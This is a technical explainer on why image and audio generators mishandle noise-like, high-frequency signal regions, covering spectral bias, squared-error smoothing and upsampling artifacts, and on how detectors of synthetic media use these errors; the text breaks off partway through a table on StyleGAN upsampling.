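# Errors of generative models in noise-like signal regions and their use in detecting synthetic media

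## What is a high-entropy region, and what does it mean to underfit one?

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of photographs, recordings or texts and then produces new items of the same kind. Some parts of such an item can be predicted from their surroundings, such as the next pixel in a clear sky, the pitch of a held vowel, or the word "of" after "in spite". Other parts, such as film grain, the hiss of an "s" or an unexpected word in a sentence, can hardly be predicted from anything nearby. Researchers have often reported that generators reproduce the predictable parts well and the noise-like parts badly, and some have built detectors of synthetic media that rely on this difference. Both "noise-like" and "badly" need defining, since "noise-like" can mean unpredictable or merely fine-grained, and "badly" has covered errors in opposite directions.

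### Entropy and surprisal

Information theory measures unpredictability in bits. Suppose a language model gives probability p to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next in a text. The surprisal of that token is −log₂ p: 1 bit if p was one half, 10 bits if p was 1 in 1,024. Entropy is the average surprisal under the true probabilities,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08.

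A high-entropy region is a part of a signal that remains very uncertain even when its surroundings are known. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) measures this uncertainty, where X is the region and Y is its surroundings. A patch of smooth sky has very low conditional entropy, but adding film grain raises it greatly, even though the patch looks nearly the same at arm's length.

No generator can predict such a region, and it doesn't have to. The average surprisal that a model gives to real data equals the entropy of the data plus an extra term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities are the true ones. Even a perfect model of a fair coin has an average surprisal of 1 bit per toss. So a large prediction error on film grain is no evidence of a bad model. The job is to produce *some* grain, with the right strength and texture and the right relation to the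 picture beneath it. Underfitting, in this literature's loose sense, is any mismatch of that sort between generated and real statistics. (The textbook sense is narrower: a model too weak to fit its own training data.)

### The power spectrum

Estimating the conditional entropy of a photograph requires a good model of photographs, but how well models capture photographs is the question being studied. Most work on images and sound therefore starts from an easier measurement, the power spectrum. A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, each with a coefficient that gives its size and position. The squared magnitude of the coefficient is the power at that wave's frequency, and these powers together show how the signal's variance is divided among frequencies. In an image, low frequencies carry the broad shapes and high frequencies carry the fine detail. Image waves run in every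 direction, so researchers usually average the power over directions to get one curve, the radial spectrum.

For photographs of natural scenes, this curve falls roughly as a power law: power is proportional to f^−α, with α near 2. The classic study is Field (1987), *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, photographed woodland and found the scale invariance associated with such a law, meaning that the statistics stay the same when the scale of the view changes. The exponent varies with the subject. Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, measured 2.454 on a small set of everyday photographs and attributed the excess over 2 to man-made objects, whose smooth surfaces have less fine detail than foliage. Gaussian noise, the random speckle that diffusion models add to images in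 training, has a flat spectrum, with equal power at every frequency.

Dieleman found no power law in the waveforms of speech and music clips, whose average spectrum peaks around 300 to 400 Hz. However, *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Falck, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) lists audio alongside images and video among the signals that have one. The disagreement may be due to how the audio is represented, because Dieleman did find a power law when he turned the clips into mel-spectrograms (pictures of energy by time and pitch) and took the spectrum of those pictures.

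### High frequency is not high entropy

High frequency and unpredictability are separate properties, though many papers on image detection more or less treat the top of the spectrum as the unpredictable part. A steady 10 kHz tone is high-frequency but entirely predictable, because anyone who knows its frequency and two successive samples can compute all the rest. White noise is unpredictable at every frequency, including the low ones. A silent recording with a single click in it has the same flat spectrum as white noise, even though almost all its samples are zero.

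A signal's power spectrum sets an upper limit on its entropy, because a Gaussian signal has the highest entropy of all signals with the same spectrum. Ruderman and Bialek used this fact to calculate an upper bound on information from their measured spectrum. Their woodland pictures were strongly non-Gaussian, so the true figure is below that bound. The obvious reason is that the pictures contain edges. An edge has plenty of high-frequency power, but its fine-scale waves line up with its coarse ones, and a viewer who has seen half of the edge can guess the other half.

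Text has no frequency axis running from coarse to fine, so, as Dieleman notes, the frequency view of generation doesn't really apply to language models. The nearest substitute is to replace each token with its surprisal and treat the resulting series as a signal. The spectrum of that series describes how quickly surprisal rises and falls along the text, but the unpredictable words have to be identified from the surprisals themselves.

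### A worked example

In photographs, the high-frequency band is still a high-entropy region, and simple arithmetic shows why. Take a square image 256 pixels wide whose power falls exactly as 1/f². The finest wave that fits along a row has 128 cycles, so the range from 1 to 128 cycles contains seven octaves, or doublings of frequency. A thin ring of the frequency plane at radius f, with width df, contains about 2πf df coefficients. Each has power proportional to 1/f², so the ring's total power is proportional to 2π df/f. Summing over any octave gives 2π ln 2, so each octave has one seventh of the variance.

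| Octave (cycles per image) | Coefficients | Share of coefficients | Share of variance, α = 2 | Share of variance, α = 2.454 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 9 | 0.02% | 14.3% | 30.4% |
| 2–4 | 38 | 0.07% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| 4–8 | 151 | 0.3% | 14.3% | 16.2% |
| 8–16 | 603 | 1.2% | 14.3% | 11.8% |
| 16–32 | 2,413 | 4.7% | 14.3% | 8.6% |
| 32–64 | 9,651 | 18.8% | 14.3% | 6.3% |
| 64–128 | 38,604 | 75.0% | 14.3% | 4.6% |

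(The counts are areas of rings. They leave out the corners of the frequency grid, where diagonal waves go beyond 128 cycles.)

The top octave thus has about 14% of the variance and 75% of the coefficients, and a typical coefficient there has about 1/4,096 of the variance of one in the bottom octave. With Dieleman's steeper exponent, the top octave's share of the variance drops below 5%, so a model could get three quarters of the coefficients wrong and still account for nearly all of the variance. Neural networks tend to learn low-frequency or high-variance structure first, a tendency known as spectral bias, so they can neglect the top octave. A detector can then check tens of thousands of coefficients in that band for errors.

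Brelstaff (1995) sums up Field's result as roughly equal information in each octave. That isn't quite right in Shannon's sense, because the octaves are equal in variance rather than information. Entropy adds up over coefficients and grows only with the logarithm of each coefficient's variance, so the top octave, which has the most coefficients, can hold far more than a seventh of the entropy.

### The generators

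Six kinds of system come up repeatedly in this literature. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. Training the two networks against each other improves both. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds Gaussian noise to real images step by step. It can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise.

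Running those steps on every pixel takes a lot of computation. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, run them on a much smaller compressed grid, then use a network called a decoder to expand that grid into an image. The decoder usually comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images and restore them. In *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) explains that plain VAEs produce blurry pictures because training on squared error pushes each output towards an average. Averaging is about the simplest way to underfit a high-entropy region, because the average of many equally plausible grain patterns is smooth.

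Autoregressive models, including most language models, build an item piece by piece, with each piece conditional on the ones before it. Image versions often generate tokens for patches, which a decoder turns into pixels. According to Shirvani, the first DALL-E, OpenAI's 2021 text-to-image model, represents a 256 × 256 pixel image as a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, so the decoder has to fill in 64 pixels per token. Going from a coarse grid to a finer one is called upsampling, and GANs and diffusion networks also do it.

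In audio generation, the last stage may be a vocoder or the decoder of a neural codec. A vocoder turns a spectrogram or other acoustic features into a waveform. An ordinary spectrogram discards phase (where each wave is in its cycle), so the vocoder must generate it. A neural codec compresses sound into a short series of tokens and reconstructs the sound with a decoder, so a system can generate speech much as a language model generates text.

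### Three ways to get the noise wrong

Generated noise can have too little energy. Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, averaged the spectra of 10,000 bedroom pictures from each of ten generators and compared them with those of real bedroom pictures. All five diffusion models tended to have less energy than the real pictures near the top of the spectrum. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes diffusion images as usually smoother than photographs, and says the two differ more as frequency increases.

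A generated image can also have too much high-frequency energy. Four of the five GANs in the comparison by Ricker and colleagues had raised high frequencies. In *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019) found that the spectra of real face photographs kept falling steeply near the highest frequencies, roughly as the inverse fourth power of frequency, while those of most generators flattened out. Of the generators they tested, two autoencoder-based models were at the extremes, with VQ-VAE2 producing the least high-frequency content and ALAE the most.

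So a "high-frequency gap" may be a deficit or a surplus, and sometimes the same model has both. The latent diffusion model that Ricker and colleagues tested had a surplus at high frequencies, like a GAN, but a deficit at still higher ones, as diffusion models tend to have. Which of the two a study finds depends a good deal on which frequencies it calls high. Dzanic and colleagues fitted their curves to frequencies above 0.75, on a scale where 1 is the corner of the frequency grid. For a square image, that band lies entirely in the corners of the grid, which hold diagonal waves that the octave table leaves out. They also averaged magnitudes instead of powers, which halves the exponent, so their fourth power is not comparable with Field's square.

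In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some generated images had too much high-frequency energy and others too little. Instead of total energy, they therefore measured how far the log power at the highest frequency rises above its minimum in the tail of the spectrum. A spectrum that keeps falling to the highest frequency scores zero. Real photographs scored close to zero, and images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models scored higher. A generator's images can therefore have too little energy over most of the high band and still have a rise at the last few frequencies that marks them as generated.

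In the remaining kind of error, the generated noise has the right amount of energy but the wrong dependence on the rest of the signal. In real recordings, camera noise varies with brightness, and the hiss in speech comes and goes with the syllables. Hidekel, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR*, measured the correlation between the 0 to 4 kHz band and the 7 to 8 kHz band, and found that it drops from about 0.6 in real speech to around zero or below in fake speech. A generator can still make this error when its average power spectrum is perfect, because the spectrum measures only how much power each frequency has, not how the frequencies vary together.

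### How to read a detector's score

A detector gives each item a score, and a threshold converts that score into a verdict of real or fake. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, and it depends on both the threshold and the mix of real and fake items. If one image in a hundred is fake, a detector that labels every image real is 99% accurate. Li and colleagues instead report balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on real and generated images, which does not depend on the mix.

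AUC (also written AUROC) is the probability that a detector ranks a random generated item above a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is calculated without choosing a threshold, so a high AUC can hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates, which matters to a platform that screens millions of uploads. The best ready-made GAN detector that Ricker and colleagues tried on diffusion images had an average AUC of 0.914, but it caught only 25.7% of the fakes when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1% of real images.

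Speech researchers prefer the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. A lower EER is better, and random guessing gives 50%. In a comparison that Hidekel and colleagues compiled, one speech detector has an EER of 1.90% on a standard benchmark and 10.46% on recordings gathered "in the wild". At 10.46%, the detector flags about one real recording in ten as fake and misses about one fake in ten.

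None of these scores show what the detector relies on. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a test of this in which researchers regenerated real photographs with Stable Diffusion 2.1, then swapped frequency bands between each original and its near-identical copy. Images with real low frequencies and regenerated high ones tended to pass as real, and restoring only a narrow band of the lowest real frequencies was enough to change the verdict from fake to real. A detector can evidently work very well without relying on the noise, so good detection results are weak evidence that generators get the noise wrong.

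The first question is whether generators really misrepresent the noise-like part of a signal, or whether upsampling layers, sampling settings and badly matched test data explain the mismatch researchers have measured. The second is whether the mismatch will remain large enough for a detector to use as models grow and architectures change.

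## Why would training leave the noise-like part of a signal until last?

Training can fail on the noise-like part of a signal in two ways. The network may learn that part so slowly that training stops first, or the training objective may give a better score to an output without the noise, in which case more training won't add it. Papers on generators mostly cite slow learning, which they call spectral bias, and trace it to experiments on a rather different task.

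### Spectral bias in regression networks

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to output the height of a curve at any point z between 0 and 1. The curve was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Gradient descent fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one, so the size of the waves can't explain the order. In a test with handwritten digits, the network learned the true labels before it learned high-frequency noise that the researchers had added to them.

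Part of their explanation is that a network needs large weights to make its output change rapidly, and gradient descent increases the weights only gradually. They also found that small random changes to a trained network's weights damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones, which suggests that fast waves depend on many finely adjusted weights.

Frequency in these experiments measures how quickly the output changes when the *input* changes, whereas the frequency of an image measures how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel within one output. A network that outputs the same fine checkerboard for every input is a constant function, so its frequency is zero in the first sense and as high as possible in the second. Learning low frequencies first therefore doesn't imply learning broad shapes before film grain. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) distinguishes function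 frequency from image frequency. The two turned out to be related in image classifiers, whose spectral bias is sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images.

Amplitude also matters a lot when a network produces images, although it did not affect the learning order in the sine-wave experiment. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, trained a GAN's generator, without its discriminator, to reproduce ten given images under squared pixel error. On photographs of faces, it tended to learn low frequencies earlier. They then made artificial images with two equally strong peaks in the spectrum, one at a low frequency and one at a high frequency. With two of the four upsampling methods they tried, the generator learned both peaks at about the same speed. All four versions did badly between the peaks, where the images had little power, because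 squared error barely penalises mistakes at weak frequencies.

A broader definition covers both cases. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) splits a network's error into independent components, the eigenfunctions of a suitable operator, and defines spectral bias as a difference in how fast those components shrink during training. Sine waves are one possible set of components, but for a generator the natural set comes from the covariance of the training data.

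### A denoiser simple enough to solve

Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, worked this out for a simplified diffusion model. The network in a diffusion model is a denoiser, trained to take a real image with added Gaussian noise of variance σ² and estimate the original with as little squared error as possible. Wang and Pehlevan replaced the network with a linear one, D(x) = Wx + b, with a separate matrix W for each noise level. The mean and covariance of the data are the only properties that affect how this denoiser trains, so a set of photographs and a set of Gaussian patterns that share them would train it identically.

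The covariance matrix records how each pixel varies with every other. Diagonalising it gives patterns, called eigenmodes, whose strengths are uncorrelated across the data set. The variance of each mode's strength is λ. In pictures of faces, the modes with large λ are coarse variations in shape, and those with small λ are fine texture. If the statistics are the same everywhere in the picture, the eigenmodes are Fourier waves and the values of λ are the power spectrum. If that spectrum falls as a power law, the highest frequencies have the smallest λ.

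For data with a mean of zero, the training problem then splits into many separate problems with one unknown each. Along a single mode, the denoiser multiplies the noisy strength by a number w, and its expected squared error is

L(w) = λ(1 − w)² + σ²w².

The first term is the cost of removing signal, and the second is the cost of letting noise through. The best compromise is w* = λ/(λ + σ²), which is close to 1 for a mode much stronger than the noise and close to 0 for a mode that the noise drowns. The slope of the error is

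dL/dw = 2(σ² + λ)(w − w*),

so gradient descent with a small learning rate η brings w towards w* exponentially in training time τ:

w(τ) − w* = [w(0) − w*] e^(−2η(σ² + λ)τ).

The speed is therefore proportional to σ² + λ. At a low noise level of σ² = 0.001, a coarse mode with λ = 1 has a relative speed of 1.001 and a fine mode with λ = 0.01 has a relative speed of 0.011, so the fine mode converges about 91 times more slowly. When the coarse mode has covered 99% of the distance to its best value, the fine mode has covered about 5%.

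At σ² = 1 the speeds are 2 and 1.01, and the fine mode is only half as fast as the coarse one. That doesn't help much, because at that noise level the best w for the fine mode is about 0.01 and the denoiser has almost nothing to learn about it. The denoiser has to learn fine modes at low noise levels, where the speeds differ most. (The noise schedule, which sets how much training each noise level gets, therefore also affects the outcome.)

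Wang and Pehlevan also solved the generation process, in which the denoiser runs repeatedly as the noise level falls, to get the variance of the generated images along every mode at every moment in training. They defined a mode's learning time as the training time its generated variance takes to get halfway, on a logarithmic scale, from its starting value to the true one. This time is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so a mode with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn.

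In a 256-pixel picture with a 1/f² spectrum, a typical coefficient in the top octave has 1/4,096 the variance of one in the bottom octave, so the law implies that it takes about 4,096 times as long to learn.

Making the linear network deeper or convolutional doesn't remove the effect. A two-layer version follows nearly the same law, although each weight traces an S-shaped curve. A convolutional version whose filter spans the whole image learns Fourier waves as its modes. Sharing weights across positions multiplies all its learning speeds by the same factor, so it learns every mode sooner but in the same order.

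### What trained networks do

Wang and Pehlevan next trained nonlinear networks and fitted a power law, time ∝ λ^(−α), to the learning times. The linear theory predicts an α of about 1. They fitted modes that started with too little variance separately from those that started with too much.

| Denoiser | Data | α, variance starts too low | α, variance starts too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network (theory) | Any | about 1 | about 1 |
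| Fully connected network | Gaussian, 512 dimensions | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Fully connected network | Faces, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Linear convolution, 15-pixel filter (simulation) | Faces, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Linear convolution, 3-pixel filter (simulation) | Faces, 32 × 32 pixels | −0.48 | 0.21 |
| Convolutional U-Net | Faces, 32 × 32 pixels | about 0 | about 0 |

On Gaussian data, the fully connected network followed the theory closely. On faces and three other sets of small images, higher-variance modes were still learned first, but the differences in speed were much smaller. With an exponent of 0.35 to 0.48, a mode with 4,096 times less variance takes about 20 to 50 times as long to learn, rather than 4,096 times as long.

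The face experiment also shows that slow learning can leave a signal with too much energy or too little. Only 57 of the fitted modes started with too little variance, while 2,914 started with too much. The network's early samples were full of noise, with the outline of a face already visible underneath, and training gradually removed the excess. Stopping early would have left the fine detail too strong, whereas in the linear model with its weights starting at zero, it would have left the detail too weak. So whether the energy at high frequencies is too low or too high doesn't by itself show whether slow learning is the cause.

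The convolutional U-Net, for years the standard network in image diffusion, is the exception. Modes that needed more variance gained it at almost the same time, and those that needed less lost it together somewhat later. Samples from early in training showed small coherent patches instead of the outline of a face. Wang and Pehlevan suspect that the small filters are the cause, because a filter three pixels wide affects a broad range of frequencies, so the network can't adjust one frequency without changing others. In their simulation with such a filter, among the modes whose variance had to grow, the weaker ones even reached their target first.

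The number of channels (parallel feature maps) also mattered. Convolutional networks with 4 channels learned slowly and in order of variance, while those with 128 learned nearly all modes at once. Wang and Pehlevan think this depends on the ratio of the network's channels to the input's. An ordinary colour picture has only 3 channels, but some recent systems run diffusion on compressed representations with 64 to 768, where the inverse-variance law could become relevant again.

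A U-Net still learns some image statistics later than others. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained one on small greyscale photographs and tested it on "clones", random Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance as the photographs. For about the first 1,000 training steps it denoised the clones and the photographs equally well, so it was using only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which for a uniform texture are equivalent to the power spectrum. After that it did better on the photographs, so it had begun to use structure that the covariance doesn't capture, such as edges.

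In the simplified model that Bardone and colleagues analysed, the number of samples a denoiser needs grows in proportion to the dimension d of the data for pairwise structure, and at least in proportion to d³ for higher-order structure. If the two kinds of structure are correlated, the number needed for higher-order structure grows only in proportion to d, which may be why the photographs took only a thousand steps. On this account, a half-trained model could already produce images with a good power spectrum while their fine detail still had the wrong relation to the rest of the picture.

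### Why squared error makes noise too quiet

The other mechanism has nothing to do with speed. Suppose a network receives some conditioning X, such as a spectrogram or a compressed code, and has to output a value Y, such as one sample of hiss. For a given X, the expected squared error of an output c is

E[(Y − c)² | X] = Var(Y | X) + (E[Y | X] − c)².

The network controls only the second term, which is zero when c equals the conditional mean, E[Y | X]. If Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and X provides no information about Y, the best output is 0, a value that never occurs in real data.

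The law of total variance gives the strength of such an output:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The left side is the variance of the real signal. The first term on the right is the variance of the perfectly trained network's output, and the second is the variance that the output lacks. If the conditioning explains 20% of the variance in some frequency band, the output has 20% of the real power there, which makes the band about 7 dB too quiet (10 log₁₀ 0.2 ≈ −7). The power loss is about half a decibel where the conditioning explains 90% of the variance, and 20 dB where it explains 1%. The loss is therefore concentrated in high-entropy regions, whatever their frequency.

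Squared error penalises realistic noise heavily. If the real band has a variance of 1, the conditional mean has an error of 0.8 and silence has an error of 1. A network that produced perfect hiss, drawn afresh from the correct distribution given X, would do worse than silence, with an error of 1.6, because the real and generated hiss would each contribute an independent 0.8.

Turning the band up by 7 dB would correct its power spectrum, but the band would still depend too strongly on the rest of the signal. In a real recording, the correlation between the band and its best prediction from X is √0.2, or about 0.45. The network outputs that prediction, so its correlation is 1 at any volume. Hidekel and colleagues, however, found too little correlation between high and low bands in fake speech, which suggests that something else went wrong in the systems they studied.

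This argument applies to any network that gives one fixed output for each input and learns from squared error. Examples include the blurry plain VAE, a network that enlarges photographs, and a vocoder that learns only from waveform error. Training on absolute error instead leads to the conditional median, which is just as smooth when the noise is symmetrical. The decoder of a latent diffusion model is also deterministic, but its developers usually train it partly against a discriminator, which can penalise missing texture.

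Models that sample the missing variation avoid the problem. An autoregressive model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. A GAN starts from random numbers, and training it against a discriminator doesn't favor the average.

The case of diffusion models is less obvious, because they do learn from squared error. *Rethinking Diffusion Model in High Dimension* (Zheng and Zheng, 2025) shows that the three usual formulations, two of diffusion and one of flow matching, all train the network to output the conditional mean of the clean image given the noisy one. Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion that many recent generators use. It mixes an image x₁ with noise x₀ in the proportions t and 1 − t, and the network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points from the noise towards the image. *Preconditioned Flow Matching* (Ahamed, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026)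 divides the flow-matching loss into the same two parts as above, an avoidable error and a variance that no network can remove.

A flow-matching model doesn't output one of these means, though. It starts from random noise and takes many small steps, and the starting noise supplies the variation. Wang and Pehlevan solved the process for the best possible linear network. Along a mode of variance λ, the strength c of the pattern obeys

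dc/dt = c · [tλ − (1 − t)] / [t²λ + (1 − t)²],

which has the solution c(t) = c(0) √(t²λ + (1 − t)²). At t = 1 this is √λ c(0). The starting noise has a variance of 1, so the generated images have a variance of exactly λ along the mode, however small λ is.

That result assumes infinitely many steps. With a single step from t = 0 to t = 1, the same network outputs zero along every mode, so it produces the average image. With two equal steps, the final strength is c(0) λ/(1 + λ), which makes a mode with λ = 1 6 dB too weak and a mode with λ = 0.01 20 dB too weak. A model that takes too few steps therefore produces output closer to the conditional mean and loses its weakest modes first, unless its developers trained it specifically for sampling in few steps.

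### Do the errors fade with training?

Of the two mechanisms, only slow learning should produce errors that shrink as training continues. A deterministic network with a squared-error objective should still leave out the noise however long it trains, and its output may even get closer to the too-smooth optimum.

Recent theory mostly supports the prediction about slow learning. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) examines linear flow matching and finds that the model can learn features one after another, so part of the variation in the data is temporarily missing. When all modes had equal weight, the model eventually recovered the optimal velocity field. *Transformers Learn the Optimal DDPM Denoiser for Multi-Token GMMs* (2026) extends the theory to transformers, which earlier work on diffusion model training had left out.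 It finds that gradient descent brings the transformer to the optimal denoiser when the data come from a mixture of Gaussians.

In Gaussian flow matching, Ahamed and colleagues found that a linear network learns a mode with variance λ at a speed proportional to (1 − t)² + t²λ. All modes are equally fast at t = 0, where the input is pure noise. Near t = 1, where the input is almost a clean image, the speed is proportional to λ, and the number of training steps grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest variances. Lack of capacity isn't the cause, because the network can represent the correct answer exactly. The loss also weights the error in each mode by that mode's variance, so it can level off while the lowest-variance modes are still badly wrong, and a developer who watches only the loss would miss the problem.

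Ahamed and colleagues don't extend these results to nonlinear networks or to the adaptive optimisers that most developers use. Wang and Pehlevan measured milder exponents on faces, which is a reason to expect smaller differences in practice. *Delving into Latent Spectral Biasing of Video VAEs for Superior Diffusability* (2025) also analyses flow matching mode by mode, for compressed video, and reports that training is faster when the compressed representation has a few strong modes.

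Degeorge, Couairon and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on images in *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching*. They trained JiT, a transformer that generates pixels directly by flow matching, so its errors can't come from a separate decoder. Its images had less high-frequency power than real photographs, and the deficit grew towards the top of the spectrum, where it reached nearly 60% (about 4 dB). Some high-frequency power was still missing at the end of training, although the low frequencies had the right power by then.

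Degeorge and colleagues suggest that the early emphasis on low frequencies permanently reduces the model's ability to produce high ones. The evidence that this loss is permanent is thin. It includes a small network that didn't learn the higher of two frequencies during its run, but the network might have learned it with more training. If the bottom octave of a 256-pixel image took 1,000 steps to learn, the top octave would take about 4 million under the 1/λ law, and the longest JiT runs had 750,000. An error that fades in theory could easily persist through any training run that someone is willing to pay for.

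Their attempt to fix the problem is consistent with this explanation. Early in training, they used a loss that compares Fourier coefficients and gives weak frequencies more influence. After 50,000 to 75,000 steps, the model had smaller errors at both low and high frequencies than a model trained with the ordinary loss. Later it stopped improving, and the ordinary model overtook it. Switching from the frequency loss to the ordinary loss partway through training gave the best results in both bands.

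The benefit was largest early in training. Degeorge and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a classifier extracts from real and generated images; lower is better. For one model size, the switch lowered FID from 26.90 to 19.47 after 80 passes through the data, but only from 14.46 to 12.93 after 320. This is roughly what we would expect if the weighting mainly affects how soon the model learns fine detail, although FID is a poor measure of noise.

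Spectra like these show *relative* error, which can rise with frequency even when no frequency is slower to learn. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) makes this point about networks that learn to solve a physics equation. Suppose a network leaves an error of variance 0.001 in every mode. That is 0.1% of the variance of a mode with λ = 1 and 10% of the variance of a mode with λ = 0.01. If the leftover error is independent of the signal, it adds power, so it can't explain JiT's deficit. It might contribute to the flattened spectral tails that Dzanic and colleagues found in other generators.

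If unequal variances were the only obstacle, developers could rescale the data so that all modes had similar variance. Ahamed and colleagues did something similar. They applied an invertible transformation that made the data more even, trained the model on the result, and mapped its samples back. This improved both the samples' weak directions and FID.

But *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports the opposite for a transformer that predicts clean image patches. In patches of 16 × 16 pixels, 8 of the 768 directions hold 90% of the variance. Giving all directions equal variance worsened FID from 10.19 to 132.95, so the transformer apparently relies on concentrating on a few strong directions. With equal variances, squared error counts a mistake in the noise-like directions as heavily as a mistake in the shapes, and a network of limited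 size may not be able to model both. Limited capacity could therefore cause part of the error in the weak directions, and longer training wouldn't remove that part.

Memorisation also limits how long a model can usefully train on a finite data set. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, analysed very wide networks and found that a diffusion model learns the general features of its data from strongest to weakest, and much later begins to memorise individual training images. In the simplest case they solved, memorisation comes later than general learning by a factor that grows with the number of training images per dimension. A large data set therefore gives the model more time to learn the weak modes before it starts memorising. A model trained far past that point would produce realistic film grain because it would be copying whole training photographs, including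 their grain.

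## Do the high-frequency errors of image generators come from learning or from their building blocks?

Slow learning and squared error both explain the errors through training. In 2020, several research groups proposed that the errors of GANs have a structural cause, the upsampling layers, which stay in the network however long it trains. A GAN's generator typically starts from a tiny grid of values, perhaps eight wide, and repeatedly doubles its width until it reaches the size of the finished picture. Each doubling creates new positions in the grid, and the values that fill them affect the spectrum.

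### How doubling a grid copies its spectrum

The simplest way to fill the new positions is with zeros. Transposed convolution, the usual upsampling layer in early GANs, amounts to placing a zero next to every value and then applying a trained filter. For example, a row of four equal pixels, 1 1 1 1, is constant, so all its power is at frequency zero. Adding the zeros turns it into 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0, which is the sum of a constant ½ and a wave that alternates between +½ and −½. That wave has the highest frequency a row of pixels can hold, so half of the row's power is now at that frequency.

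The same thing happens at every frequency. If a row of N values has Fourier coefficients x̂ₖ, inserting a zero after each value gives a row of 2N values with coefficients x̂₍ₖ mod N₎, which is the old spectrum written out twice. A wave with k cycles therefore also produces a wave with N − k cycles, and the strong low frequencies of a photograph reappear just below the top of the new spectrum. *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation* (2022) proves the two-dimensional version, in which the strong zero-frequency component recurs at regular intervals. Later doublings duplicate these copies, so the spectrum of the finished image can contain a grid of them.

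Nearest-neighbour upsampling fills each gap by repeating the value beside it, and bilinear upsampling fills it with the average of the two neighbours. Both are equivalent to inserting zeros and then applying a fixed smoothing filter. If each filter is scaled to leave the lowest frequencies unchanged, the nearest-neighbour filter multiplies the power at angular frequency ω by cos²(ω/2), and the bilinear filter by cos⁴(ω/2). Both factors fall to zero at the highest frequency, ω = π.

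Suppose a row of 64 pixels has power exactly proportional to 1/f², and a generator doubles its length to 128 pixels, where the top frequency is 64 cycles. The table gives the power after doubling as a multiple of the power in a 128-pixel row with a 1/f² spectrum.

| Cycles per row | Zero insertion | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 48 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 225 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
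| 63 | 3,969 | 2.4 | 0.001 |

Zero insertion leaves far too much content near the top of the frequency range, and bilinear upsampling leaves almost none. Nearest-neighbour upsampling happens to come within a factor of about 2.5 of the correct amount. A trained filter follows each method and could, in principle, correct the result, but it often doesn't, and the dispute was about why.

### Upsampling or filters?

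Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) attributed the high-frequency errors to upsampling in *Watch your Up-Convolution*. They trained a small network to shrink photographs to half their width and enlarge them again. With transposed convolution the output had a lot of extra high-frequency noise, and with interpolation it had too little high-frequency power, as the table would suggest. They then added a loss that compared the output's radial spectrum with the average spectrum of real images. A single 3 × 3 filter after the upsampling couldn't correct the errors, however heavily they weighted this loss, but three layers of 5 × 5 filters largely could.

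Their simple detector computed an image's radial spectrum and passed it to a support vector machine, a standard classifier. On a collection of large face pictures it reached 100% accuracy, and 16 labelled images were enough to train it. It also reached 100% on faces from four GANs trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. On small faces cut from manipulated videos, its accuracy was 85% for single frames and 90% for whole videos. From the shape of the spectra, Durall and colleagues inferred that the fakes in the large-face collection either came from generators that interpolate or had been blurred, whereas the four CelebA GANs used transposed convolution. The detector may therefore have relied on opposite errors in the two data sets, with too little high-frequency energy in the large fake faces and too much in the CelebA fakes.

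Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, also suspected upsampling, but they looked at the whole two-dimensional spectrum instead of averaging over directions. They used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. The average spectra of several GANs showed grid-like patterns that were missing from those of real pictures. A linear classifier using image spectra distinguished 1,024-pixel StyleGAN faces from real ones without error in 10,000 test images. The same kind of classifier was only 76% accurate when it used pixels.

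To test whether upsampling causes the high-frequency errors, Frank and colleagues trained StyleGAN three times on bedroom pictures, changing only the upsampling method. The third version used a binomial filter, which smooths over a wider area than a bilinear filter.

| Upsampling in StyleGAN | Linear classifier on pixels | Linear classifier on spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 74.8% | 98.2% |
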